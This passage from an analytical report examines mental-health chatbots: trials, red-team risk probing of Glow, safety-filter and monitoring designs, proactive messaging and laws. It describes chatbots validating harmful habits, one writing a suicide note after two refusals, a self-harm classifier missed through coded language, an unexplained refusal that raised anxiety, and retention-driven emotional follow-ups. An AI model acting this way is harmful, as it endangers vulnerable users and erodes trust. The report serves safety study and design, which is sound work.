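Clinicians and researchers read the conversations throughout the Therabot trial, and no group used the chatbot without this monitoring. The monitoring probably affected the safety record more than the depression scores. Staff intervened 28 times, so at least 78 of the 106 people never got a call or a correction, and direct human contact is unlikely to explain most of the average improvement. But everyone knew that staff were reading, which may have made some people feel looked after and others hold back.

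The safety record can't be credited to the chatbot in the same way. Nobody knows what would have happened to the people involved in those 15 safety interventions if a flashing button had been their only way to reach a human. In Dartmouth's announcement, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team has to be able to step in, possibly right away.

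Those 28 interventions also don't measure harm. The waiting-list group had no conversations to review, so there is no comparable count. The trial was far too small to detect a change in self-harm, including a doubling of the risk. Even at the rate among the outreach trial's usual care patients, about 3% in 18 months, there would be about a one-in-three chance of a single case among 106 people in eight weeks.

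This monitoring is also hard to scale up. If the 20,180 people flagged in the PHQ-9 example used Therabot as much as the trial's participants did and needed help as often, staff would have to step in about 5,300 times in eight weeks, or about 95 times a day. To find those cases the same way, staff would have to read more than five million messages from users, plus the chatbot's replies.

### When the conversations end

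Participants became more attached to Therabot than the researchers expected. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Some gave it nicknames or wrote "just to check in", and several told it they loved it. Therabot was trained to acknowledge this and ask about the feelings behind it.

Jacobson sees the bond as an ingredient of therapy, and research on human therapists supports that view. But Valley News (2026) quotes Heinz as saying that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and his team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. In the same article, Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no role in the project, worries that a therapist available 24 hours a day can create dependency. He deliberately isn't available around the clock to his own patients, except in emergencies.

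A chatbot that writes every day makes this harder, because people come to expect the next message. If the messages stop, someone who is depressed could feel that yet another person has lost interest in them. The 28 interventions include no case of this kind of disappointment, and the Therabot group still had the app when they answered the eight-week questionnaires.

### Why volunteers say little about cold contact

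Before Therabot sent its first prompt, each participant had responded to an advertisement, answered questions about their symptoms, agreed to take part and installed the app, so they knew who was writing and why. The trial has no data on how people would react to an unsolicited message without knowing who sent it or why.

The same selection explains the high rate of use. On Weibo, 44% of the people messaged responded in any way, whereas 95% of those given Therabot used it. The 1,497 people whom the Dartmouth team screened but didn't enrol would be a better guide to the wider public, though they too had volunteered.

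Consent also allowed staff to ring someone in danger, because they had the person's number and the person had agreed that staff would read the conversations. The counsellors on Instagram had no way of knowing who or where anyone was, and neither would a chatbot that made cold contact. In a crisis, it could keep talking and show the button, as Therabot did, but staff could not ring the person.

### Woebot, an older and simpler chatbot

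The trial that first drew attention to therapy chatbots was much smaller. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reported a trial of 70 people aged 18 to 28, recruited through a university social media site. Woebot, made by Darcy's employer, taught cognitive behavioural therapy techniques through scripted conversation. For two weeks, 34 participants used it and the others got information to read.

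Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44, but anxiety didn't differ significantly between the groups, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Across the 14 studies of such chatbots in the review, depression improved consistently in the short term, while results for anxiety were mixed.

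Woebot followed scripts, so it couldn't improvise medical advice as Therabot did. But the trial can't show that the product was safe, because 34 people over two weeks is too small and short a test to reveal any but the most common harms. The company closed the app at the end of June 2025.

### Ash, with far less human involvement

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 users of Ash for ten weeks. Ash is a commercial therapy chatbot that also runs on a generative model, and Hull and Zhang work for its maker, Slingshot AI. All the participants had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on a similar anxiety questionnaire. After each chat, Ash suggested topics for the next one, but the researchers sent no daily reminders, so the study is mainly evidence about conversations that people start themselves.

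Depression among Ash users had fallen by the end, with an effect size of 0.93, but there was no control group, so this only compares users with their own earlier scores. Dividing the improvement in Therabot's waiting-list group by its standard deviation gives an effect of about 0.71 in eight weeks without a chatbot. The two effect sizes may not have been calculated in exactly the same way, but they suggest that much of Ash's apparent benefit could have occurred without it. Hull and colleagues also classed 48% of Ash users as non-responders.

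Ash's safety figures look better than they are. By week six, only 5 of the 218 people with scores to compare (2.3%) were worse on the PHQ-9. Hull and colleagues contrast this with the 12% reported for people on waiting lists. But another 87 users had no score to compare, and the study included only people who had completed at least one follow-up, so it would have missed anyone who deleted the app after a terrible first conversation.

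The software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises. Clinicians reviewed all 76 and found that the flags were right and that Ash had directed the person to suitable help. This is weaker oversight than Therabot's, because the clinicians only checked that Ash had given out the information and did not phone people themselves.

The team also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. This is reassuring, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 0.25%. At that rate, the software would have missed about 19 crises across all the sessions and caught only about 80% of the total. Neither the flags nor the questionnaires would reveal self-harm that someone never mentioned.

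Like the Dartmouth team, Hull and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and they warn that their results don't apply to this group. A service that contacts people because they seem depressed can't rely on the same exclusion, because it would have to contact them to ask about suicidal thoughts.

### A "proactive" trial about prevention

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, which gave some of 486 American undergraduates an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. "Proactive" here means supporting students before distress becomes a clinical problem, so the trial is less close to unrequested contact than its title suggests. Students with the app reported more positive emotions, more resilience and less loneliness than those without it.

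The trial's abstract doesn't mention Flourish starting conversations. Even if the app did start them, the trial compared students who had the app with students waiting for it, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the app writing first. The trial also didn't select students for depression, so it is weak evidence about people whom a service has flagged as at risk.

### Therabot with fewer readers and more data

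As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved studies. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. It also reports that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the chatbot to the public. Heinz doubts that the US Food and Drug Administration will ever approve Therabot, because the agency is used to judging products that don't change.

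Jacobson told Pushkin that he expects a public version to have less human oversight than the trial did, but still some, with software flagging the messages that a human should see. This is the only affordable option for a large service, but it depends on the software detecting problems that nobody anticipated, such as the infection advice in the trial.

Jacobson also wants to combine Therabot with his research on phone data, so that the chatbot could detect that someone had slept badly or hadn't left home all week and bring it up first. His team has done about 40 studies on predicting symptoms from such data, but phone sensing has performed poorly on new groups of people, so the chatbot would probably often be wrong. The team's 2024 trial also didn't test messages that depend on a judgement about how someone is doing, because Therabot prompted participants every day regardless.

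## Testing safeguards before release: the Glow study and proposed safety designs

The Therabot team discovered the chatbot's infection advice only after participants had read it. Developers can find some failures earlier by asking testers to provoke failures before release. In 2026 researchers did this with Glow, a chatbot that coaches people on substance use and HIV prevention, recruiting testers from the groups who would use it. Glow teaches DBT skills, as the outreach trial's website did, and a depression chatbot could easily fail in the same ways. However, Glow isn't for depression, and it doesn't flag people or write to them first.

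### How testers tried to make Glow fail

A risk probe is a message meant to draw a harmful reply from a chatbot. In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with 34 people from a community health organisation in Los Angeles: 28 clients with recent substance use or a high risk of HIV, and six staff. In a 90-minute session, each person named a habit they had struggled with, such as drinking after a rejection. A separate language model listed five or six ways Glow might respond badly, and the person chose up to three. The model then suggested messages that might trigger those failures, and the person included them in a conversation with Glow.

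Glow has two agents. An assessment agent asks what led to a recent episode of drinking or drug use, including the person's feelings and thoughts. A skills agent then suggests DBT skills that could have broken this chain of events.

| | Assessment agent | Skills agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes tested | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Handled well | 8 (44%) | 19 (90%) | 27 (69%) |
| Handled badly | 10 | 2 | 12 |

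Wang and colleagues report that Glow handled 27 of 37 distinct probes well (73%). However, the two agents' totals add up to 39, as do the successes and failures. The researchers do not explain the extra two. The simplest explanation is that two probes went to both agents, for a total of 39 tests. The success rate per test would then be 69%.

The gap between the agents is larger than chance would usually produce, but they received different sets of probes. The skills agent received more probes about setting boundaries and noticing distress, the two kinds that neither agent failed. Excluding those probes, the assessment agent handled 5 of 15 well and the skills agent 10 of 12, so most of the gap remains.

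### Why assessing may be riskier than coaching

An assessment agent has to keep people talking, and agreeing with them is an easy way to do that. When one tester asked whether it was reasonable to keep drinking until their anxiety went away, Glow replied that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious" and moved on to its next question. Another tester wrote that smoking nearly all day kept them functioning, and Glow answered, "That makes total sense." Wang and colleagues call this kind of agreement an "empathy trap". DBT therapists learn to "only validate the valid", which in the first case would mean acknowledging the tester's anxiety without endorsing drinking as the solution.

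The skills agent had more information because it could read the finished assessment. One tester asked why they should stop doing something that brought some relief and didn't hurt anyone. The agent replied that the tester had earlier described feeling even worse once the numbness wore off, and asked what they thought about that.

This explanation is plausible, but the agents also had different instructions, and nobody tested whether the assessment agent's replies would improve with the same background. If the explanation is right, it is a concern for a chatbot that writes first, because the chatbot begins with assessment, when it knows least about the person, and the flag that prompted it to write may well be wrong. Someone who says "I've stopped seeing my friends because I only drag them down" could get the same warm agreement.

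The study was also small, and one researcher judged the replies under a clinician's supervision but without standard criteria. The results are contradictory because the counts include no failures by the assessment agent on setting boundaries, but the text describes one. The team excluded people with a recent suicide attempt, ongoing self-harm, or suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, and none of the seven categories of probe was specifically about suicide. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence of how Glow handles a suicidal user.

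### Four layers of protection

In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, Boit and Patil (2025) propose surrounding a language model with several safeguards. They have not tested the design, so the evidence for each safeguard has to come from other systems.

The first layer checks each incoming message for signs of acute danger, using keywords and a small classifier. If the risk score passes a threshold, the system withholds the message from the language model and either shows crisis numbers or alerts a therapist. This stops the model from generating a reply to someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan, but only if the check detects the disclosure.

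*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited a similar classifier in Ash, the commercial therapy chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed in 20,000 real conversations. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for such thoughts, and the classifier missed it when they later used only the code.

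Ash's language model, which its developers had trained to handle risk, gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The three misses are a good reason to have a second safeguard. But another language model had flagged conversations for the clinicians to review, so they would not have seen most of the cases it missed. The clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, but six cases are too few to establish how often it fails.

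In the second layer, the system searches a collection of approved material and gives the model relevant passages to use in its reply. This addresses invented or garbled advice, which was common in the Glow study. Glow misdescribed DBT skills 27 times, including 14 mistakes about a four-part technique for calming intense emotion. In one case it left out muscle relaxation. Wang and colleagues recommend the same remedy but haven't tested it. HopeBot already works this way, but its study didn't test whether that helps. Accurate material alone also isn't enough to make a chatbot safe, since self-harm rose in the outreach trial's skills group.

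The third layer checks the model's reply before the person sees it, for example for contempt, commands or information about lethal methods. If the reply fails, the system generates a new one or sends a prepared message. A filter that worked would be an improvement on Therabot's approach, in which staff corrected replies afterwards. Boit and Patil report no test of their filter, and it would probably have passed some of Glow's worst replies, such as "That makes total sense," which is polite and compassionate and mentions no banned topic.

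A filter also needs rules that experts can apply consistently. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters assessed 94 items from mental health conversations. They agreed on 80 items under the rule on crisis resources and 76 under the rule on referral. If trained people disagree about referral in nearly one case in five, automated checks will sometimes enforce a judgement that a competent clinician would reject.

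In the fourth layer, therapists regularly read anonymised conversations and suggest changes to the chatbot's instructions. This could reveal unexpected problems like Therabot's infection advice. But it can't replace live monitoring, because a review the following week comes too late for the person in the conversation, and a therapist can't tell from anonymised records whom to call.

Boit and Patil suggest comparing the full design with a "minimally safe" chatbot that has only the incoming risk check and the reply filter. They reason, rightly, that it would be unethical to deny anyone those two protections. But because both groups would have them, researchers couldn't tell from the comparison whether the protections work. They would have to test them separately, on simulated or recorded conversations.

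### Why checks on single replies miss worsening

A chatbot's replies can each pass a filter but together encourage a depressed person to withdraw, which can deepen depression. Suppose the person says they have cancelled dinner with a friend, and the chatbot replies that everyone needs rest. When they say that friends are exhausting, it agrees that some friendships are draining. A few messages later, it promises that it will always be there to listen.

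In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played the users, each with one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, and one of six aims, such as getting agreement with a harmful belief or becoming close to the chatbot. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

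The scores rose as the conversations went on, steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. A gradual rise is arguably harder for a filter to catch because no single reply stands out. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ten-turn simulations, in which a user's paranoia and a chatbot's replies amplified each other.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. When a reply in a conversation first scored 7 or more, they replaced it with a safer version, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with a continuation from the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. The two versions of the conversation initially differed by only one reply, so this is strong evidence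 that early mistakes contribute to later ones. But the estimated effect was only about 0.4 on the scoring scale, so correcting one reply doesn't make the rest of a conversation safe.

These results can't show how often real conversations go wrong. The simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure, which probably explains some of the rise. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions generally scored better than older ones, except for Grok. But a depressed person can push a chatbot towards agreement without being told to, just by repeating that things are hopeless.

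Software has to read the conversation as a whole to detect worsening. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a Sword Health system that does this for risk of self-harm or harm to others. A classifier reads each message together with everything before it. If it finds a risk, a second model checks whether the risk is real and current, since people also exaggerate and talk about the past. If it is, the system instructs the chatbot to ask about safety and offer suitable help while maintaining its rapport with the user. Boit and Patil would instead remove the model from the conversation at that point.

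Psychologists judged the replies in simulated conversations. With the system switched on, the estimated chance of a proper response to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for one chatbot and from 28.3% to 87.5% for another. However, the psychologists agreed only moderately on what counted as proper.

Timing was a weakness. The system detected 92% of the conversations that psychologists considered risky, but only 57% of the individual messages. In about 21% of the risky conversations, it first reacted two or more turns after the psychologists did. This delay matters because someone describing a plan to die could leave the chat within two turns. Some of the delay may not be an error, though, because the psychologists often disagreed about the exact turn themselves.

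The system is also designed to detect danger to life, so it could miss a chatbot that slowly talks someone out of seeing their friends. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) propose a detector for this less obvious harm. It uses the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words to estimate how a reply shifts the emotional state of the conversation. They designed it for children's chatbots, so developers would need to test it again with depressed adults.

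### What people with lived experience asked for

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems, then held workshops with seven others who represent such people. The survey accepted only people whom a chatbot had already affected badly, so it can't show how common harm is, but it does illustrate possible harms. For example, one person who asked for ways to reduce anxiety became more anxious when the chatbot refused to help and didn't properly explain why.

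The workshop participants wanted a chatbot to acknowledge someone's feelings and ask questions before suggesting solutions. They also wanted it to state its limits and remind people that it isn't human, especially in emotional conversations. If it couldn't help, they wanted it to end the conversation safely and direct the person to support available where they live. One participant thought that only models built for mental health, and studied for a long time, should be allowed to discuss it.

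Some of these requests conflict. Glow's assessment agent was acknowledging feelings when it fell into the empathy trap. Under the DBT rule, a chatbot can avoid this by saying that someone's exhaustion sounds real without agreeing that their friends would be better off without them. Ending a conversation safely is harder. The person whose anxiety grew after a refusal needed at least an explanation and somewhere else to turn. Chandra and colleagues studied chatbots that people had chosen to use, and a refusal would probably feel worse from a chatbot that had started the conversation.

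Experts interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) considered human connection essential in a crisis. But the 53 people surveyed had turned to AI in a crisis because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. If a chatbot tells them "please talk to someone you trust," they may feel unable to do it. The chatbot could first help with a smaller step, such as drafting a text to a friend.

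### How many staff a handover needs

A service can estimate how much staff time it will need before it sends any messages. Suppose its software flags 24,800 people and the chatbot writes to all of them. If 20% reply, it has 4,960 conversations. If 10% of the people who reply disclose suicidal thoughts and the chatbot refers them all to staff, there are 496 handovers. At half an hour each, these take 248 hours, or 31 eight-hour shifts.

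These percentages are only illustrative, and modest changes to them make a big difference.

| Assumptions | Replies | Handovers | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reply, 10% disclose | 4,960 | 496 | 248 |
| 20% reply, 20% disclose | 4,960 | 992 | 496 |
| 44% reply (as on Weibo), 10% disclose | 10,912 | 1,091 | 546 |

False alarms add to the work. In the random sample of Ash conversations, the model that selected cases for clinicians picked 11 conversations and was right on 6. At that rate, staff would have to open about 909 conversations to find the 496 people. Half an hour is also short for assessing a stranger's risk, agreeing on what they will do next and writing a record, and it leaves no time for a follow-up call the next day.

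The total number of hours also understates the staffing needed, because people may disclose suicidal thoughts at any time of day, and not at an even rate. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for 30 days takes 720 hours, almost three times the 248 hours of conversation. If the 496 handovers arrived at random over the month, about a third would still come while that person was busy with someone else. With two people on duty, about 5% would come while both were busy, but the service would be paying for 1,440 hours. Evening peaks would make the waits longer.

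A service that writes first has one advantage over a crisis line because it can control how many conversations it starts. Sending every message at once could produce hundreds of handovers in an evening. If staff can take 20 handovers a day, the chatbot can write to 1,000 people a day and reach all 24,800 in under four weeks. It can also slow down if more people reply than expected.

### At night, when nobody answers, and when the person refuses

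An easy precaution is to send first messages only when staff will be on duty for the next several hours. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone who gets a message at noon may not feel able to answer until two in the morning, when they can't sleep.

If no staff are available at that hour, the chatbot should say so and give the time they will be back. It should also offer a button that connects the person directly to a crisis service that is open now. Telling someone "Someone will be in touch soon" is dangerous if nobody will read the alert until morning, because the person may wait for that call instead of calling anyone else. A service that can't arrange night cover, through its own staff or an agreement with a crisis line, shouldn't send unrequested messages to people it believes are at risk.

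An alert can also go unanswered during the day. The software should treat a handover as complete only when a human has reached the person. If the first worker doesn't accept within a minute or two, the alert should go to a second worker and then to an outside crisis service that has agreed to take it. Meanwhile, the chatbot can stay in the conversation, tell the person what is happening and keep the crisis number visible. The Ash audit counted a conversation as a success if Ash had given crisis resources, so it can't show whether anyone used them or got through.

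*The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots* recommends that people be able to move from the chatbot to a human therapist, but not everyone will want to. Some will refuse because they were wrongly flagged as at risk, and the chatbot should accept that and stop. Others may fear the police or a hospital, as many Koko users did, or may not want to be a burden. If the chatbot asks them once what worries them about talking to a person, it could find an option they would accept, such as texting instead of a call.

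If someone has suicidal thoughts but no plan and still refuses further help, the service should generally respect that. The chatbot can offer to help them write down what has got them through bad nights before, and ask whether it may check in the next day. Repeating a hotline number after every message would probably drive them away. Ending the conversation would be worse, and the Therabot team was right to keep it open when people refused further help.

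The hardest case is someone who describes an immediate plan and refuses all contact. A human should decide what to do, because a classifier's mistake could send police to someone who was quoting a song. Whether that human may or must alert others depends partly on the law. As with Sam's diary app, the service should have explained at the start that it might alert others. Otherwise, the person could reasonably feel trapped by a conversation they hadn't asked for.

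Developers can test all of this before release with few resources. Team members could pose as users at three in the morning on a public holiday, disclose a plan, refuse the first offer of help and time how long a human takes to reply.

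## Consumer chatbots that message first, and the laws that apply to them

Hundreds of millions of people use consumer chatbots, and unlike the people who tested Glow, they usually aren't looking for failures. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was training some of its chatbots to send users follow-up messages they hadn't requested. This contact was within a service people already used, and nothing in the reports suggests that Meta chose recipients because they seemed depressed.

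### Meta's follow-up messages

The chatbots were characters that people had created with AI Studio, a Meta tool that requires no programming. The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* relays the rules from training materials that Business Insider had seen. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, but no more if the person ignored it. It could refer to earlier conversations but had to avoid emotional or controversial topics unless the user had already raised them.

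In one sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks and offered ideas for a film night. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* reports that the materials gave the aim as improving "re-engagement and user retention". According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, a Meta spokesperson instead said the messages let users explore topics of interest and have "more meaningful conversations". These aims can coincide, but they conflict when a user would be better off putting the phone down.

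The limit of one unanswered message is stricter than the Weibo team's limit of five automatic messages to someone who never replied. It protects people who ignore unwelcome messages, but it does less for someone who replies out of loneliness, because a reply presumably makes them eligible for another follow-up.

Meta confirmed the test but wouldn't tell Business Insider which features were already public. It has since cut back its AI characters. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta paused teenagers' access to them worldwide in January 2026, but not adults' access. In August it stopped people from creating or editing characters, according to an update to Meta's (2024) post announcing AI Studio. Existing characters stayed active, but the update doesn't mention follow-up messages, so it is unclear whether any still send them.

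Meta is still interested in software that acts first. In September 2026 it launched Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, reports that people can talk to Muse in its own app or on WhatsApp, and that it connects to their Facebook and Instagram profiles. Meta presents Muse as help with tasks such as planning a trip, not as mental health support, but those profiles could contain the kind of posts that the Weibo classifier searched for suicidal thoughts.

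### How a retention goal could make a flag harmful

Suppose a company tests two follow-up messages on similar groups of users. One asks about films, and 20% of people reply. The other reads, "You seemed really down last week. I keep thinking about you," and 25% reply. A team judged on retention would choose the second, but the test wouldn't record how the message affected the 75% who didn't reply.

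A depression flag could make this worse by identifying the people most likely to respond to such a message. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Software trained to maximize replies could learn that people who write about being lonely at three in the morning tend to come back when a chatbot sounds worried about them.

Meta's rule on emotional topics would protect people judged at risk of depression least. It would allow the chatbot to follow up with someone who had told it they felt worthless, because they had raised the topic themselves, whereas someone who had discussed only films would get a question about films.

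Measured by retention, an app does better with a user who is awake and miserable every night than with one who recovers, sees more of their friends and may then stop opening it.

All of this is plausible, but no public evidence shows that Meta combined its follow-ups with a depression flag, or that a follow-up harmed a depressed person. Families have sued AI companies over suicides, but MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes those lawsuits as concerning prolonged conversations with chatbots, not messages chatbots sent first.

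### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

Some users say that they are in danger, so a company doesn't always have to infer it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. According to MPR News, OpenAI claims 900 million weekly users. If that is right, 0.15% is 1.35 million people a week.

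Because these conversations are so rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false flags. Suppose the true share of users having them is 0.15% and a classifier finds 85% of those users. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 780 other users, a far lower false-positive rate than the PHQ-9's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. The 0.15% estimate also leaves out people who only hint at suicide and those who tell the chatbot nothing.

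OpenAI reports that in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, ChatGPT's updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use. The standards are also open to dispute, since the clinicians who rated replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The test assessed the wording of replies, so it can't show whether anyone contacted a crisis line afterwards.

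### From a crisis number to an alert

ChatGPT and Meta AI direct people who mention suicide to crisis services. Over the past year or so, their makers have also started a form of handover by alerting other people, usually relatives or friends with no training.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes what happens when software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team reviews the situation and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. The company expects some false alarms but considers them better than staying silent.

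OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them first. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

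The design improves on Samaritans Radar by letting the user choose who hears about a crisis. The warning also gives the user a chance to speak first, though someone determined to hide a plan could learn from it what to stop typing.

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the feature was only a small step. People can avoid it by using another account. If the chosen person turns down the invitation, the rejection could add to the user's distress. Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to work with crisis lines so that a trained person can join the conversation. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no figures.

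Meta launched its own alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, UK, Australia and Canada. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that staff check every chat its software flags and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. This will alert parents to some teenagers in danger whom a stricter rule would miss. But a parent can be the reason a teenager is distressed, and a false alarm could discourage a teenager from confiding in anyone, including the chatbot.

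Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone of any age seems at imminent risk in a chat with Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. It doesn't report how many of those people were in danger or what happened when responders arrived.

Human review limits how far any of these systems can grow. OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of the 1.35 million people a week in the ChatGPT estimate.

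### When nobody else knew

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows what can happen when someone tells a chatbot that they are suicidal and it alerts no one. Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known that she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had used it for recipes and job applications, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry.

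When she told the chatbot, Harry, about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeking professional help and calling 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. It twice refused to write her daughter's suicide note, but wrote it the third time she asked.

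An audit like the one of Ash would probably have counted the chatbot's reply to Rottenberg's disclosure as a success because it contained a crisis number. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who worked on the pilot of the outreach trial's skills programme, read the log for NPR. She would have started by asking when the first suicidal thought had come that morning and what had happened just before it. She also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

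Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can know this, and Rottenberg, who was ashamed of how she felt, might have hidden it from everyone. An alert might have helped, since she was living with her parents and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. But Trusted Contact didn't exist until 15 months after her death, and she would have had to nominate someone to receive the alert.

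One case can't show how often an alert or a follow-up message would prevent a death, but it weakens the assumption that doing nothing is the safe choice. Much of the argument against cold contact depends on how often software wrongly flags strangers. When someone has repeatedly told a chatbot that they are suicidal, a mistake is much less likely, and the company may be the only one that knows.

### One message, several laws

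Suppose a companion app has a character called Mia. On Sunday a user called Dana tells Mia that she can't see the point of anything any more. The app's software flags her as possibly depressed. She doesn't open the app again, and on Friday she receives this:

> "It's Mia. You sounded so low on Sunday and I've been worried sick. Come and talk to me tonight?"

Dana may welcome the message, but software can't feel the worry it expresses. The message gives her no crisis number and asks her to come back to the app instead of suggesting that she talk to a person. Whether the message is legal depends on her age and where she lives.

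### China's measures on human-like services

China has some of the most detailed rules. Five government agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises each article. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and tools that answer factual questions, so it isn't clear how they would treat a general assistant that a user has turned into a therapist, as Rottenberg did.

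In China, if a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If someone's life may be at risk, for instance because they say they intend to kill themselves, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact, using details the user gave at registration. China thus requires something close to what OpenAI offers adults as an option, though the law firm's summary doesn't mention a human check before the alert.

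Providers must not please users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI, and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) quotes a Chinese legal scholar who expects the rules to steer companies away from "high user stickiness", the same goal that Meta called retention in its training materials.

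The fines are too small to matter much to a large company. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). The authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut the service down would be a greater threat to such a company.

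The draft, released in December 2025, went further by requiring a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, call this logistically complicated. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. Latham & Watkins list no takeover requirement in the final measures. Dropping it avoids that risk and spares providers the staffing problem, but leaves more of the response to relatives, who may not know what to say.

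The measures also in effect require providers to flag users who show extreme emotions, because a provider can't respond to those emotions without looking for them. Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), thinks regulators will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection.

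In Dana's case, the provider's duties would have begun on Sunday. If her remark counted as an extreme emotion, Mia should have replied with something calming and encouraged her to seek help. If it suggested that she intended to kill herself, the provider should have promptly contacted the person she had named, and a message from Mia five days later would not have met that duty. Friday's message could also break the rule against inducing dependence, because it uses pretended worry to bring her back. But the firm's summary lists no rule against a chatbot writing first. If Dana were a minor and Mia played her girlfriend or sister, the provider couldn't offer her the character.

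### American companion laws

American states have mostly regulated what a companion chatbot does after a user mentions suicide. In California, an operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Singer and Sheehan note that users can sue for damages, whereas China relies on regulators.

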